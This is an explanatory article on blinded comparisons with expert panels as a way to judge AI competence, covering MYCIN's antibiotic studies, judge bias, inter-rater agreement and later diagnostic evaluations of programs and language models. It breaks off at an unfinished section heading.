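# Blinded comparison with expert panels as a method for judging AI competence

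## How a blinded comparison with an expert panel works

A blinded comparison with an expert panel tests how well an AI system does professional work. The system and qualified people work on the same cases, and experts then judge the results without knowing which came from the AI. Researchers at Stanford University arrived at the design in the 1970s while testing MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. Others have since applied it to diagnoses, medical consultations, business documents, research ideas and software.

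### Why experts judge, and why they judge blind

The simpler test of competence is an exam with an answer key, and many AI benchmarks take this form. Each question has one correct answer, a computer marks the answers, and anyone can repeat the test cheaply. Much professional work has no such key. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains why even medicine often lacks one. A patient with a severe infection may die despite the best available treatment, and another may recover on the wrong drug, so the outcome does not show whether the prescription was right. Office work is even harder to mark as simply right or wrong. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, reports that graders often weighed structure, style and relevance alongside correctness.

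Someone qualified therefore has to read the work and decide how good it is, but that reader may hold a machine to a different standard. MYCIN's developers suspected that the judges in their first evaluation, who knew they were assessing a program, had applied different, perhaps stricter, criteria than they would to a human consultant.

Later experimenters tested that suspicion by changing only the label on the work. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system. The 138 radiologists rated it about half a point lower under the AI label, roughly half as much as they marked down wrong advice. Among 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays, the label made no significant difference.

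Other results are mixed. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found that its 2,280 participants rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) measured a shift of 13.7 percentage points in favour of literary passages labelled as human-written. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no systematic effect on average ratings of short fiction. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with Gaube and colleagues' materials, found only a marginal effect on ratings of quality. One possible reason is that its participants saw only correct advice, and people may forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's.

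So nobody can tell in advance whether a new study will have the bias, or how large it will be. The example of the radiologists is still reason enough to blind the judges, because expert panels recruit specialists like them.

### From cases to a score

A small study of psychological advice shows the usual sequence. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed Swedish clinicians to assess answers to readers' letters in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. The newspaper's experts had written one answer to each letter, and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 produced another.

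A blinded comparison starts with choosing the cases. In one study, researchers took 26 published columns on a range of topics, gave the chatbot 20 of them as examples, and kept six for the test. They preferred recent columns because a model may repeat the published answer if the case was in its training data. The person who picks the cases can also bias the result unintentionally. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know how the program worked chose the cases.

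Next, the AI and the people work from the same information. Yu and colleagues gave MYCIN and the physicians they recruited identical written summaries of each patient. This is fair in one sense but a little artificial, since a physician would normally examine the patient, which a program of that era could not do.

The researchers then put both sets of work into one format and remove whatever gives away the source. This is easy for a prescription, because a drug name has no prose style, but harder for longer documents. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points and similar signs of AI writing from the chatbot's answers. Patwardhan and colleagues scrubbed the filenames but left style and content alone, and they concede that graders may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Heavier editing would hide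 the source better, but the judges would no longer be assessing what the system produced, and formatting is part of what makes a business document good or bad.

In a blinding check, researchers ask the judges to guess the source of each piece to find out whether the blinding held. The Swedish clinicians guessed correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. Their guesses were still correlated with their ratings. Answers they attributed to an expert averaged 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, and those they attributed to the AI averaged 2.93. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as bias towards experts. It may be, but clinicians could instead have guessed that the AI wrote an answer because they found it poor. Only an experiment that assigns the labels, like the one with the radiologists, can distinguish between these explanations.

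In a Turing test, the judge's whole task is to guess the source. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to two hidden players and has to say which is which, and then proposed having a machine play one of the parts. The machine succeeds when the interrogator guesses wrong. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a similar experiment in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a human character to play, and 36% of the time when they didn't. Only the model's manner differed between the two conditions. In an expert comparison, a judge who can identify the machine has exposed a flaw in the blinding, but still has to assess the quality of the work.

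The order in which the judges see the work should be random. Otherwise they may learn that the AI's version always comes first, or favour whichever version they read first.

The judges then give their verdicts, and the time they spend on each one varies widely. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders spent over an hour per comparison on average. In *MedSonor* (2026), a head-to-head study of medical AI models, six physicians each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds per comparison. The tasks differ, so the faster verdicts are not necessarily worse, but a table of results doesn't show how long the judges took.

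The last step is to combine the verdicts. Under a common rule for paired comparisons, the AI gets 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so five wins, two ties and three losses give a score of 60%. The score depends on how ties are counted. The same ten verdicts give 50% if only wins count and 70% if ties count as wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties.

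With more than two contestants, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each contestant a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. A contestant of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. *MedSonor* uses this model after averaging the verdicts on any comparison that several physicians judged, so that a comparison with six judges counts no more than a comparison with one.

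### Judges, reference answers and human comparators

The experts who judge the work are distinct from the people whose work they judge. In the Swedish study, the clinicians were the judges and the newspaper's columnists were the human comparators. Some studies also need a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct for a given case. A separate panel of experts may have to supply it.

*The Problem of Evaluation* distinguishes two standards for a reference answer. The answer can be what eventually turns out to be true, for example from a biopsy, or what an expert concludes from the same information the program had. If a patient has a rare infection that nobody could have suspected from the notes, a program that misses it is wrong by the first standard but right by the second. MYCIN's developers chose the experts' standard and accepted that the program would count as correct even when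 it and the experts made the same mistake.

A judge can also supply the reference. Yu and colleagues had each judge write a recommendation for every case and then classify the prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The researchers kept the judges separate from the recruited comparators, who worked at Stanford, by drawing all the judges from other institutions.

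An AI's score is hard to interpret unless the same panel also grades comparators, such as work by human specialists. If a panel approves 70% of an AI's treatment plans and 65% of specialists' plans, the AI has scored higher than the specialists, even though 70% might seem poor on its own. *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) warns against the "superhuman human" fallacy, which is measuring a program against an expert better than any who exists. A weak comparator has the opposite effect and makes an ordinary system look expert.

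### Better than a colleague, or good enough to use

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a pointwise rating, each piece gets its own score. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, used both. Raters marked single responses "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the study separately compared the chatbots in pairs. Pairwise comparison has a practical advantage because a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which of two reports is better.

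Pairwise comparisons show which of two pieces of work a judge prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. Suppose an AI system and a physician each write a discharge letter for the same ten patients. In eight cases the judge prefers the AI's letter because it is clearer and fuller, while the physician's is terse but safe. In the other two, the AI's letter gives ten times the correct dose of a drug. The AI wins 80% of the comparisons. If the judge had instead decided whether each letter could be sent, all ten of the physician's would have passed and two of the AI's would have been rejected as dangerous. An AI system can also lose every comparison to an outstanding specialist and still produce usable work.

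Pointwise ratings do not necessarily show whether an answer is good enough to use. In Franke Föyen and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the AI's advice an average of 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality and the experts' advice 3.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is unclear whether either score is high enough for advice to a distressed reader, since the scale ran from "very poor" to "very high" and no point on it meant "fit to send". Yu and colleagues did set such a threshold by including a "not acceptable" category.

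A study can also ask afterwards how good the work is in absolute terms. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and had other experts grade how bad the losing work was. The most common grade was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a grade that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. In a further 23%, the new experts thought the model's work was better than the human's after all. These grades are far more informative than the loss alone. But the researchers graded only losing work, and work that wins can still be bad if the human's version was worse.

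### Measuring agreement between judges

Since the judges' opinions are the measuring instrument, a study should report how often two judges give the same verdict on the same work. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who judged at random would sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general formula:

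κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two judges each decide whether 100 treatment plans are acceptable:

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 40 | 10 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 40 |

Two judges agree on 80 of 100 plans, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each judge accepts half the plans. If they did so at random, both would accept a given plan with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would reject it with the same probability, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

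Now suppose two other judges each accept 90 of the 100 plans. They both accept 80, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts, so they never agree that a plan is bad. Their observed agreement is still 0.80, the same as for the first two judges. But chance agreement has risen to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

The same thing happens in real panels, though less severely. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers by five AI models as correct or incorrect. Average agreement between pairs of physicians was between 80% and 89%, depending on the model, while kappa was between 0.56 and 0.66. The gap between agreement and kappa was widest for two models that got only about 14% and 17% of their answers right, so most verdicts on them were "incorrect".

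Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. The calculation above uses each judge's own rate of acceptance, which gives Cohen's kappa. Another version assumes that two judges would agree by chance half the time, and under it both pairs of judges score 0.60. Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. *MedSonor* treats a tie as a separate verdict, so a judge who calls a tie disagrees with a judge who calls a win, and its physicians agreed 59.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie against a win as half an agreement, and their graders reached 71%. On their formula, two graders who chose between win and loss by tossing coins would reach 50%. They argue that kappa suits their ordered scores less well, though weighted forms of kappa exist for ordered scales.

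## MYCIN and the meningitis cases, 1974 to 1979

### A program for choosing antibiotics

A patient with a severe infection often needs drugs before anyone knows which organism is causing it. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to grow a sample and identify what is in it, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the developers' book about the project. Meanwhile the physician has to work out the likely organisms from early signs, such as how the bacteria look under a microscope, and choose drugs that cover them. MYCIN advised physicians on that decision. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, about 450 of them according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter. A typical rule treated certain findings as evidence for a certain conclusion. The program started from the question of what to prescribe, looked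 for rules that would help answer it, and asked the physician for the facts those rules required. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. MYCIN then recommended drugs and doses, taking into account factors such as the patient's allergies and age.

MYCIN's developers had reason to think physicians needed help. They cite a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, in which 340 of 1,035 patients admitted to a community hospital received antibiotics or similar drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of those treatments rational and 66% irrational. Experts in the field were already rejecting much of what physicians prescribed before any panel evaluated MYCIN.

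### Two studies in which the judges knew

By 1973 MYCIN's developers had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia, an infection of the bloodstream, through the program and had revised its rules whenever a case exposed a problem. Two physicians on the team, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, were increasingly impressed by its recommendations and encouraged a formal experiment. *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts that the group did not want to rely on anecdotal praise, as critics had faulted many similar projects for doing. Edward Shortliffe designed the experiment and reported it in his 1974 doctoral dissertation, which described the program.

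In this first study, five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases. Each worked through one case at the terminal to see how the program behaved, then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. On forms in the printouts, they judged whether MYCIN had correctly decided that the patient needed treatment, whether it had picked out and identified the organisms that mattered, and whether its drugs suited the likely causes. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%.

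The score seemed low for a program meant to perform like an expert, but the developers did not know what an expert would have scored, because no physician's prescriptions had gone through the same review. The judges also came from Stanford, where the developers had built MYCIN. Prescribing habits and drug resistance vary between regions, so the judges' approval might not carry over to other hospitals. Some judges objected to how long the work took. They also complained that a printout gave them no feel for the patient, and wondered how the program could work with so little information.

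The second study, in the mid-1970s, dealt with several of these complaints. It again used 15 bacteremia cases, but with ten judges, five from Stanford and five from other centres. They read each patient's chart up to the point where someone had to choose a treatment, instead of a transcript of MYCIN's questions. The judges also received a small fee, but the forms were still slow to fill in, and some judges took more than 12 months to return them.

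The developers had refined the rules considerably since the first study, yet the approval rate was again about 75%. This discouraged them, but they also began to suspect that the figure reflected the judges as much as MYCIN. If specialists disagree about treatment, perhaps nobody's prescriptions can win much more than 75% approval from a panel of them.

The judges in both studies knew that the advice came from a computer, and some comments from the second study suggest that this mattered. One judge doubted that the computer had an adequate sense of how sick a patient was, adding, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge." The judge had not seen the patient either, so the objection would apply equally to the judge's own verdict, or to a specialist who advised from a chart. Remarks like this are the evidence that judges applied different criteria to a computer. They are suggestive,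 but neither study measured how many approvals MYCIN lost to this bias, if any.

Approval fell to 65% in the later, blinded study, whose judges did not know about the computer. That study also dealt with a different disease and used deliberately difficult cases, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of blinding or show whether the earlier judges had been generous.

### The blinded study

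The third study had to hide which advice came from MYCIN and show how human specialists would score, so it mixed MYCIN's prescriptions with prescriptions written by people.

The developers had by then extended the program to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The outside physician who chose the cases picked ten patients who were hard to diagnose from past records at a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. To keep the cases varied, Yu and colleagues allowed no more than three viral cases and required at least one viral, one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial case. The bacterial cases had to include one in which a stain of the spinal fluid showed bacteria and one in which it did not. In six of the ten cases the stain showed no organisms, so the choice of drugs depended on the other clinical findings.

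Each case then had ten prescriptions. MYCIN produced one, using only a summary of the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course before treatment. The developers did not change the program for the test. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty wrote prescriptions from the same summaries, as did a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The resident and the student had just finished a six-week rotation in the specialty. All eight could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked, so MYCIN had no advantage from memory or speed. The tenth prescription was the treatment that the county hospital's physicians had given, and they had more information than the summary because they had seen the patient.

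The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published clinical reports on managing meningitis. For each case they received the summary and the ten prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They were told to write down their own treatment before marking each prescription as equivalent, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Across ten cases, this produced 800 verdicts. The short checklist also solved the problem of slow replies, and the developers had their results in less than half the time the second study had taken.

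Nobody told the judges that one of the prescribers was a computer. This is stronger than ordinary blinding because the judges had no reason to look for a machine. Judges who know that one is included can try to identify it and may mark down anything that looks mechanical.

### What the judges decided

Yu and colleagues counted a prescription as acceptable if a judge called it equivalent or an acceptable alternative. A majority meant at least five of the eight judges.

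| Prescriber | Verdicts of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases with majority approval, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
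| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two verdicts out of 80. The paper's statistical test rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (p < 0.01), which is unsurprising given that one of them was a medical student. It does not show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The developers cautiously wrote that MYCIN's performance "compares favorably" with that of the Stanford specialists.

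The panel could evidently recognise expertise. The student scored well below the resident, and the resident scored below the fellow and four of the five faculty members. The fifth faculty member scored below the resident, but a ranking based on ten cases is noisy. If the judges had been unable to tell good prescribing from bad, everyone would have scored about the same, and MYCIN's tie with the faculty would have meant very little.

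The treatment the patients had actually received matched MYCIN's on majority approval and, like MYCIN's, never missed a treatable pathogen. The county hospital's physicians achieved this by prescribing more broadly than MYCIN and the faculty did. The physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Selectiveness also explains MYCIN's failures. In the three cases where it did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. One was meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had also prescribed only penicillin, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's treatment as not acceptable. The other two cases turned out to be a group B *Streptococcus* infection, for which most judges chose ampicillin and gentamicin, and a *Listeria* infection,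 for which most used a combination of two drugs.

MYCIN's penicillin covered the organism in each of these cases, as the last column of the table shows. The judges had rejected it because they thought, at the time of the decision, that one drug gave too little protection against the other possibilities. That may well have been the wiser view, but it was not unanimous. In the meningococcal case, half the panel rejected what the other half had prescribed, so no answer could have satisfied every judge who would accept only their own first choice.

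### Why the organism did not settle it

MYCIN had a perfect record on the measure in the table's last column. Yu and colleagues reported this but gave more weight to the judges' opinions, although making it the main result would have been simpler and apparently more objective. One reason is that the measure relies on hindsight, since the organism may be one that no specialist would have suspected.

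The other reason is that a prescriber must avoid unnecessary drugs as well as cover the organism. Ordering every available antibiotic would cover any treatable pathogen, but it would endanger patients, because extra drugs have toxic effects and can lead to a second infection. However, Yu and colleagues concede that overprescribing at the start is not necessarily bad, since a physician can stop the redundant drugs once the laboratory reports. Weighing these risks requires judgment, which a specialist can provide in addition to the information in a culture result.

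The patients' recovery was no better as a standard. Treatment and outcome are only loosely linked in severe infections. More basically, the patients had received the county hospital's treatment, so nobody could observe how they would have fared on MYCIN's prescription or the student's.

However, when experts judge the answers, the score depends on how cautious they are and where they trained, as the three penicillin cases illustrate. A panel more enthusiastic about single drugs would have given MYCIN a higher score, even if the program had not changed.

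The results also suggested that the developers' own target was unrealistic. They had felt that a majority of experts should approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. In the meningitis study, MYCIN reached 70% on that measure, and the five Stanford faculty members also missed the target, averaging 44%. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the faculty's ratings at 70 to 80% at best, which is higher than any they received in the published table but still below 90%.

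The judges rejected specialists' prescriptions at least as often as MYCIN's, but the scores don't measure how much harm the rejected prescriptions would have done, so a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean the program was good enough. The category "not acceptable" covered both the student who missed tuberculosis and a disagreement about adding a second drug. A hospital deciding whether to use MYCIN would want to know which kind of rejection the program had received.

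### Checking the judges

The journal had asked the developers to shorten their analysis, and some questions still bothered them after publication. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the data.

Letsinger first looked for inconsistent verdicts. In 15 verdicts, a judge did not accept a treatment that the same judge had written down. In another 22, a judge gave different marks to the same treatment for the same patient when it came from two prescribers. Altogether 37 of the 800 verdicts, or 4.6%, needed correction.

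The judges had instructions to consider only the choice of drugs, but the forms also showed doses because the developers wanted a separate opinion on those. Some judges apparently marked down prescriptions over reasonable concerns about dose, so carelessness may not be the main cause of the contradictions. Whatever the cause, the 37 contradictory verdicts average nearly four per prescriber, while MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two. The true number could be higher, because the check catches contradictions only where two prescriptions were identical.

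Letsinger then used the judges' verdicts to score one another's recommendations. He could do this because the ten prescribers often agreed. After he merged treatments that differed only trivially, an average of 4.2 remained per case, and 71 of the judges' own 80 recommendations matched one of them. The other judges had already evaluated those treatments. The remaining nine recommendations matched none, so he could not score them this way.

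The judges averaged about 70%, while the original ten prescribers averaged 58.5% in the same analysis. (The scores in the published table average 53.5% for those ten, and the difference may come from the corrections and merging.) Four of the eight judges scored higher than every prescriber. The other four scored between the first- and eighth-place prescribers.

On these figures, MYCIN did better than the Stanford specialists and ranked roughly in the middle of the national meningitis experts. The difference between the two human groups is odd because three of the five Stanford faculty members were qualified to serve as judges themselves. The developers suspected that the layout of the form caused the gap. Each judge was supposed to choose a treatment on the first page before turning over to see the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped anyone from looking ahead. A judge who did so could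 adopt a good idea or drop a bad one, which the Stanford faculty could not do. Leaving out the nine unmatched recommendations may also have made the judges look better, since a treatment that none of the ten prescribers thought of is likely to be unusual.

Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time, but they approved of one another's own treatments clearly more often. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether to accept treatments that none of them would have chosen.

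### What the study left open

Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. Ten was a practical compromise, since every extra case meant ten more prescriptions for each judge to assess. They defend the choice of hard cases by arguing that consecutive or random admissions might have been too similar to test either MYCIN or the physicians fully. They also expect that the judges would have agreed more on routine cases. Both points are plausible, but the 65% therefore applies to difficult cases and is little evidence of how MYCIN would have done on an ordinary week's admissions. *Major Lessons from This Work* later describes the cases as "randomly selected", which is hard to reconcile with the selection rules in the original paper.

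The study also tested only a narrow part of the program. The judges saw the finished prescription but not the consultation that produced it, and the study did not evaluate MYCIN's ability to recommend further diagnostic tests. The researchers say that other tests, on several hundred patient histories and published cases, confirmed the program's competence, but they give no scores. They also state that questions about acceptance by physicians, effects on patient care, cost and legal implications remained to be answered.

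### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The developers had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and no hospital ever used the program routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, explains that MYCIN worked and that a clinical trial would have taken relatively little extra effort, but that the developers were sure physicians would not put up with the program.

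To consult MYCIN, a physician had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine and paused between questions when the machine was busy, so a consultation could last 30 minutes or even an hour. A physician who wanted advice could telephone a specialist instead, and many physicians did not want advice. The developers had good evidence that physicians prescribed antibiotics badly, but the physicians seemed quite satisfied with how they chose them.

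The blinded study could not have shown any of this. The researchers had entered the cases, and the judges read the results on paper at their own desks. Keeping the computer out of view let the judges assess MYCIN's advice fairly, but it also meant they did not experience what would have annoyed a user.

Another obstacle was that MYCIN covered only bacteremia and meningitis, and a useful adviser would have had to cover many more infections. Extending it required specialists, and two of the most important, Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. It also required money. The National Institutes of Health supported the project for its first three years, but after that the developers found funders only for the computer science. Medical agencies wanted a finished product and seemed to think one could be made by copying sentences out of textbooks. The developers had also found flaws in MYCIN's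 design and preferred to start on something new.

Active work on MYCIN ended in late 1978, before most physicians had read about its success. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the journal article that made the blinded study public, appeared the following September. Within five years, MYCIN's knowledge was badly out of date. A new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN had no rules for these drugs.

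Later accounts differ on the main obstacle to MYCIN's clinical use. The IT History Society's profile *Edward Hance Shortliffe* attributes it to timing, since MYCIN came before local computer networks and so could not draw on patient records or fit into physicians' routines. This is broadly right, although the developers had considered linking it to Stanford's laboratory computers and decided that a research program did not justify the expense. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, observed that few if any programs were then active as consultants to physicians. They argued that rule-based systems become unreliable as they grow because new rules interfere with old ones in unforeseen ways. On this view, a better terminal would not have been enough, because MYCIN could not have expanded to cover the range of infections physicians see.

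The group's next program, ONCOCIN, offers some evidence for both explanations. It advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans, and physicians at Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. Using it took five to seven minutes at the terminal and replaced filling in a form by hand, which supports the developers' belief that inconvenience had been the main barrier. They had chosen the field largely because its physicians already recorded patients' data on such a form. But ONCOCIN also had the advantage that written treatment plans already set out the core of the knowledge it needed.

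## Diagnosing hard cases with a known answer, 1982 to 2026

Many researchers who built diagnostic programs tested them on difficult cases that a hospital had already solved. They checked whether the correct disease appeared in the program's differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain the patient's condition. MYCIN's developers, by contrast, chose not to judge its prescriptions mainly by the patient's eventual diagnosis. Using a known diagnosis avoids many of the problems with relying on judges' opinions, but someone still has to pick the cases, decide how much credit to give a near miss and choose the physicians for comparison.

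### INTERNIST-1 and the hospital's case records

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has long published puzzling cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital as exercises called clinicopathological conferences. An invited physician, the discussant, works through the patient's record and commits to a diagnosis before the hospital reveals the answer.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tried their program on 19 of these exercises. Unlike MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover internal medicine in general. The published exercises supplied two human comparators, the hospital's clinicians and the discussants. Miller and colleagues judged the program's performance similar in quality to the clinicians' but inferior to the discussants'.

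Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or about the order in which symptoms appeared, it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its conclusions. The developers had to examine how the program went wrong to find these faults, because a count of right and wrong answers would not have exposed them. Such an examination is practical with 19 cases but much harder with several hundred.

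### Four programs and the experts' own lists

By 1994 several diagnostic programs were on sale, with little evidence of how well they worked. Researchers tested four of them: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all based on real patients. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary the program's developer provided, so a finding was presumably lost if the program had no term for it. Each program then produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the group of experts produced a list of its own.

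The programs' lists included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had originally listed as reasonable.

However, each program also offered about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but accepted as relevant once they saw them. This makes it awkward to use the experts' list as a reference answer. Suppose the experts list eight diagnoses for a patient, and a program lists 20, including four of those eight. By the experts' list, 20% of the program's diagnoses are relevant. If the experts then accept two more, the figure rises to 30%, although the program's list hasn't changed. The experts' original list also looks incomplete, since it has only eight of the ten diagnoses they now consider relevant.

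So the experts' list was a sample of the reasonable answers, and a program could lose marks for a correct answer the experts had missed. MYCIN's judges had shown the same pattern when they approved treatments they would not have chosen themselves. Letting experts review the program's additions fixes this but introduces a bias, because it is easier to agree that a disease is worth considering than to think of it. The experts might have accepted just as many additions from another group of physicians. The result therefore shows that the standard was incomplete, but not that the programs had better ideas than physicians.

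Scoring against the correct diagnosis avoids this problem, because that diagnosis does not depend on what the experts thought of. But only one item on the list can earn credit, so a physician gets none for suspecting a dangerous disease and sensibly ruling it out.

The researchers recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. Later trials of Iliad and QMR tested that ability. In an editorial published with the study, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Kassirer (1994) gave the technology a C.

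### How the score changes the ranking

None of the four programs came first on every measure, so which was best depended on the measure. Suppose one program lists 30 diseases for each patient and includes the right one 70% of the time, while another lists five and includes it 55% of the time. The first scores higher on correct diagnoses, but the second will probably score higher on the share of its suggestions that are relevant. A physician with time to follow up only a few suggestions may well prefer the second.

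The same difficulty arises within a single system's results. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, on 143 of the *New England Journal*'s cases. The same lists of suggested diagnoses produced three different scores, depending on what counted as a success. The first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%, and the list included a correct, very close or potentially helpful diagnosis in 97.9%.

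A model's apparent skill can also depend on which part of the work is graded. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard in which language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. A test that asked only for the final answer would not have revealed that weakness.

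### Five experiments with one model

The published cases were the first of five case-based experiments in Brodeur and colleagues' article, which appeared in *Science* in April 2026. A sixth experiment compared second opinions on real emergency department patients. For the published cases, two physicians scored the model's lists and agreed on 84% of them (kappa 0.66). The model did better than physicians on 101 cases they had attempted in an earlier study. The researchers also asked it which test to order next in 136 cases, and its choice matched what the patient's doctors had done in 87.5% of them.

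Three more experiments reused cases from earlier studies, along with the scores that physicians and OpenAI's older GPT-4 had received in them:

| What the score measures | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a perfect score for written reasoning | 20 | 98% | 59% | not tested | 35% (fully trained), 22% (in training) |
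| Median score for managing the patient | 5 | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Median score for diagnosis on unreleased 1994 cases | 6 | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The cases in the first row came from a teaching program, and graders used a ten-point scale to rate how well each answer documented clinical reasoning. The researchers also measured the share of diagnoses too dangerous to miss that each answer included. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than the medians for GPT-4 or either group of physicians. A model can evidently earn nearly perfect marks for documenting its reasoning without having a clear advantage in identifying these diagnoses.

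The six cases in the last row come from the four-program study. Nobody has publicly released them, so that they remain usable as a test. The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with ordinary resources. After allowing for differences between cases and between physicians, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the gap at about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, which just misses statistical significance. It would be wrong to read this as a tie, because with only six cases and one answer from the model to each, the experiment could not distinguish a negligible advantage from a large one.

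The fifth experiment tested probability estimates. In an earlier study, 553 practitioners had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result in five primary care cases, and an expert panel had derived the reference values from published research. Overall, o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than either model's.

Brodeur and colleagues describe blinded judges only for the emergency department experiment. The physicians' marks in the table came from earlier studies, and new graders marked o1-preview's answers, whereas MYCIN's judges received human and machine work mixed together. This difference probably matters little for the published diagnoses, since the grader is comparing the name of a disease with a known answer. It matters more when the grader is rating the quality of written reasoning, because an opinion about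 the author can more easily affect the mark.

### Do checklists reward long answers?

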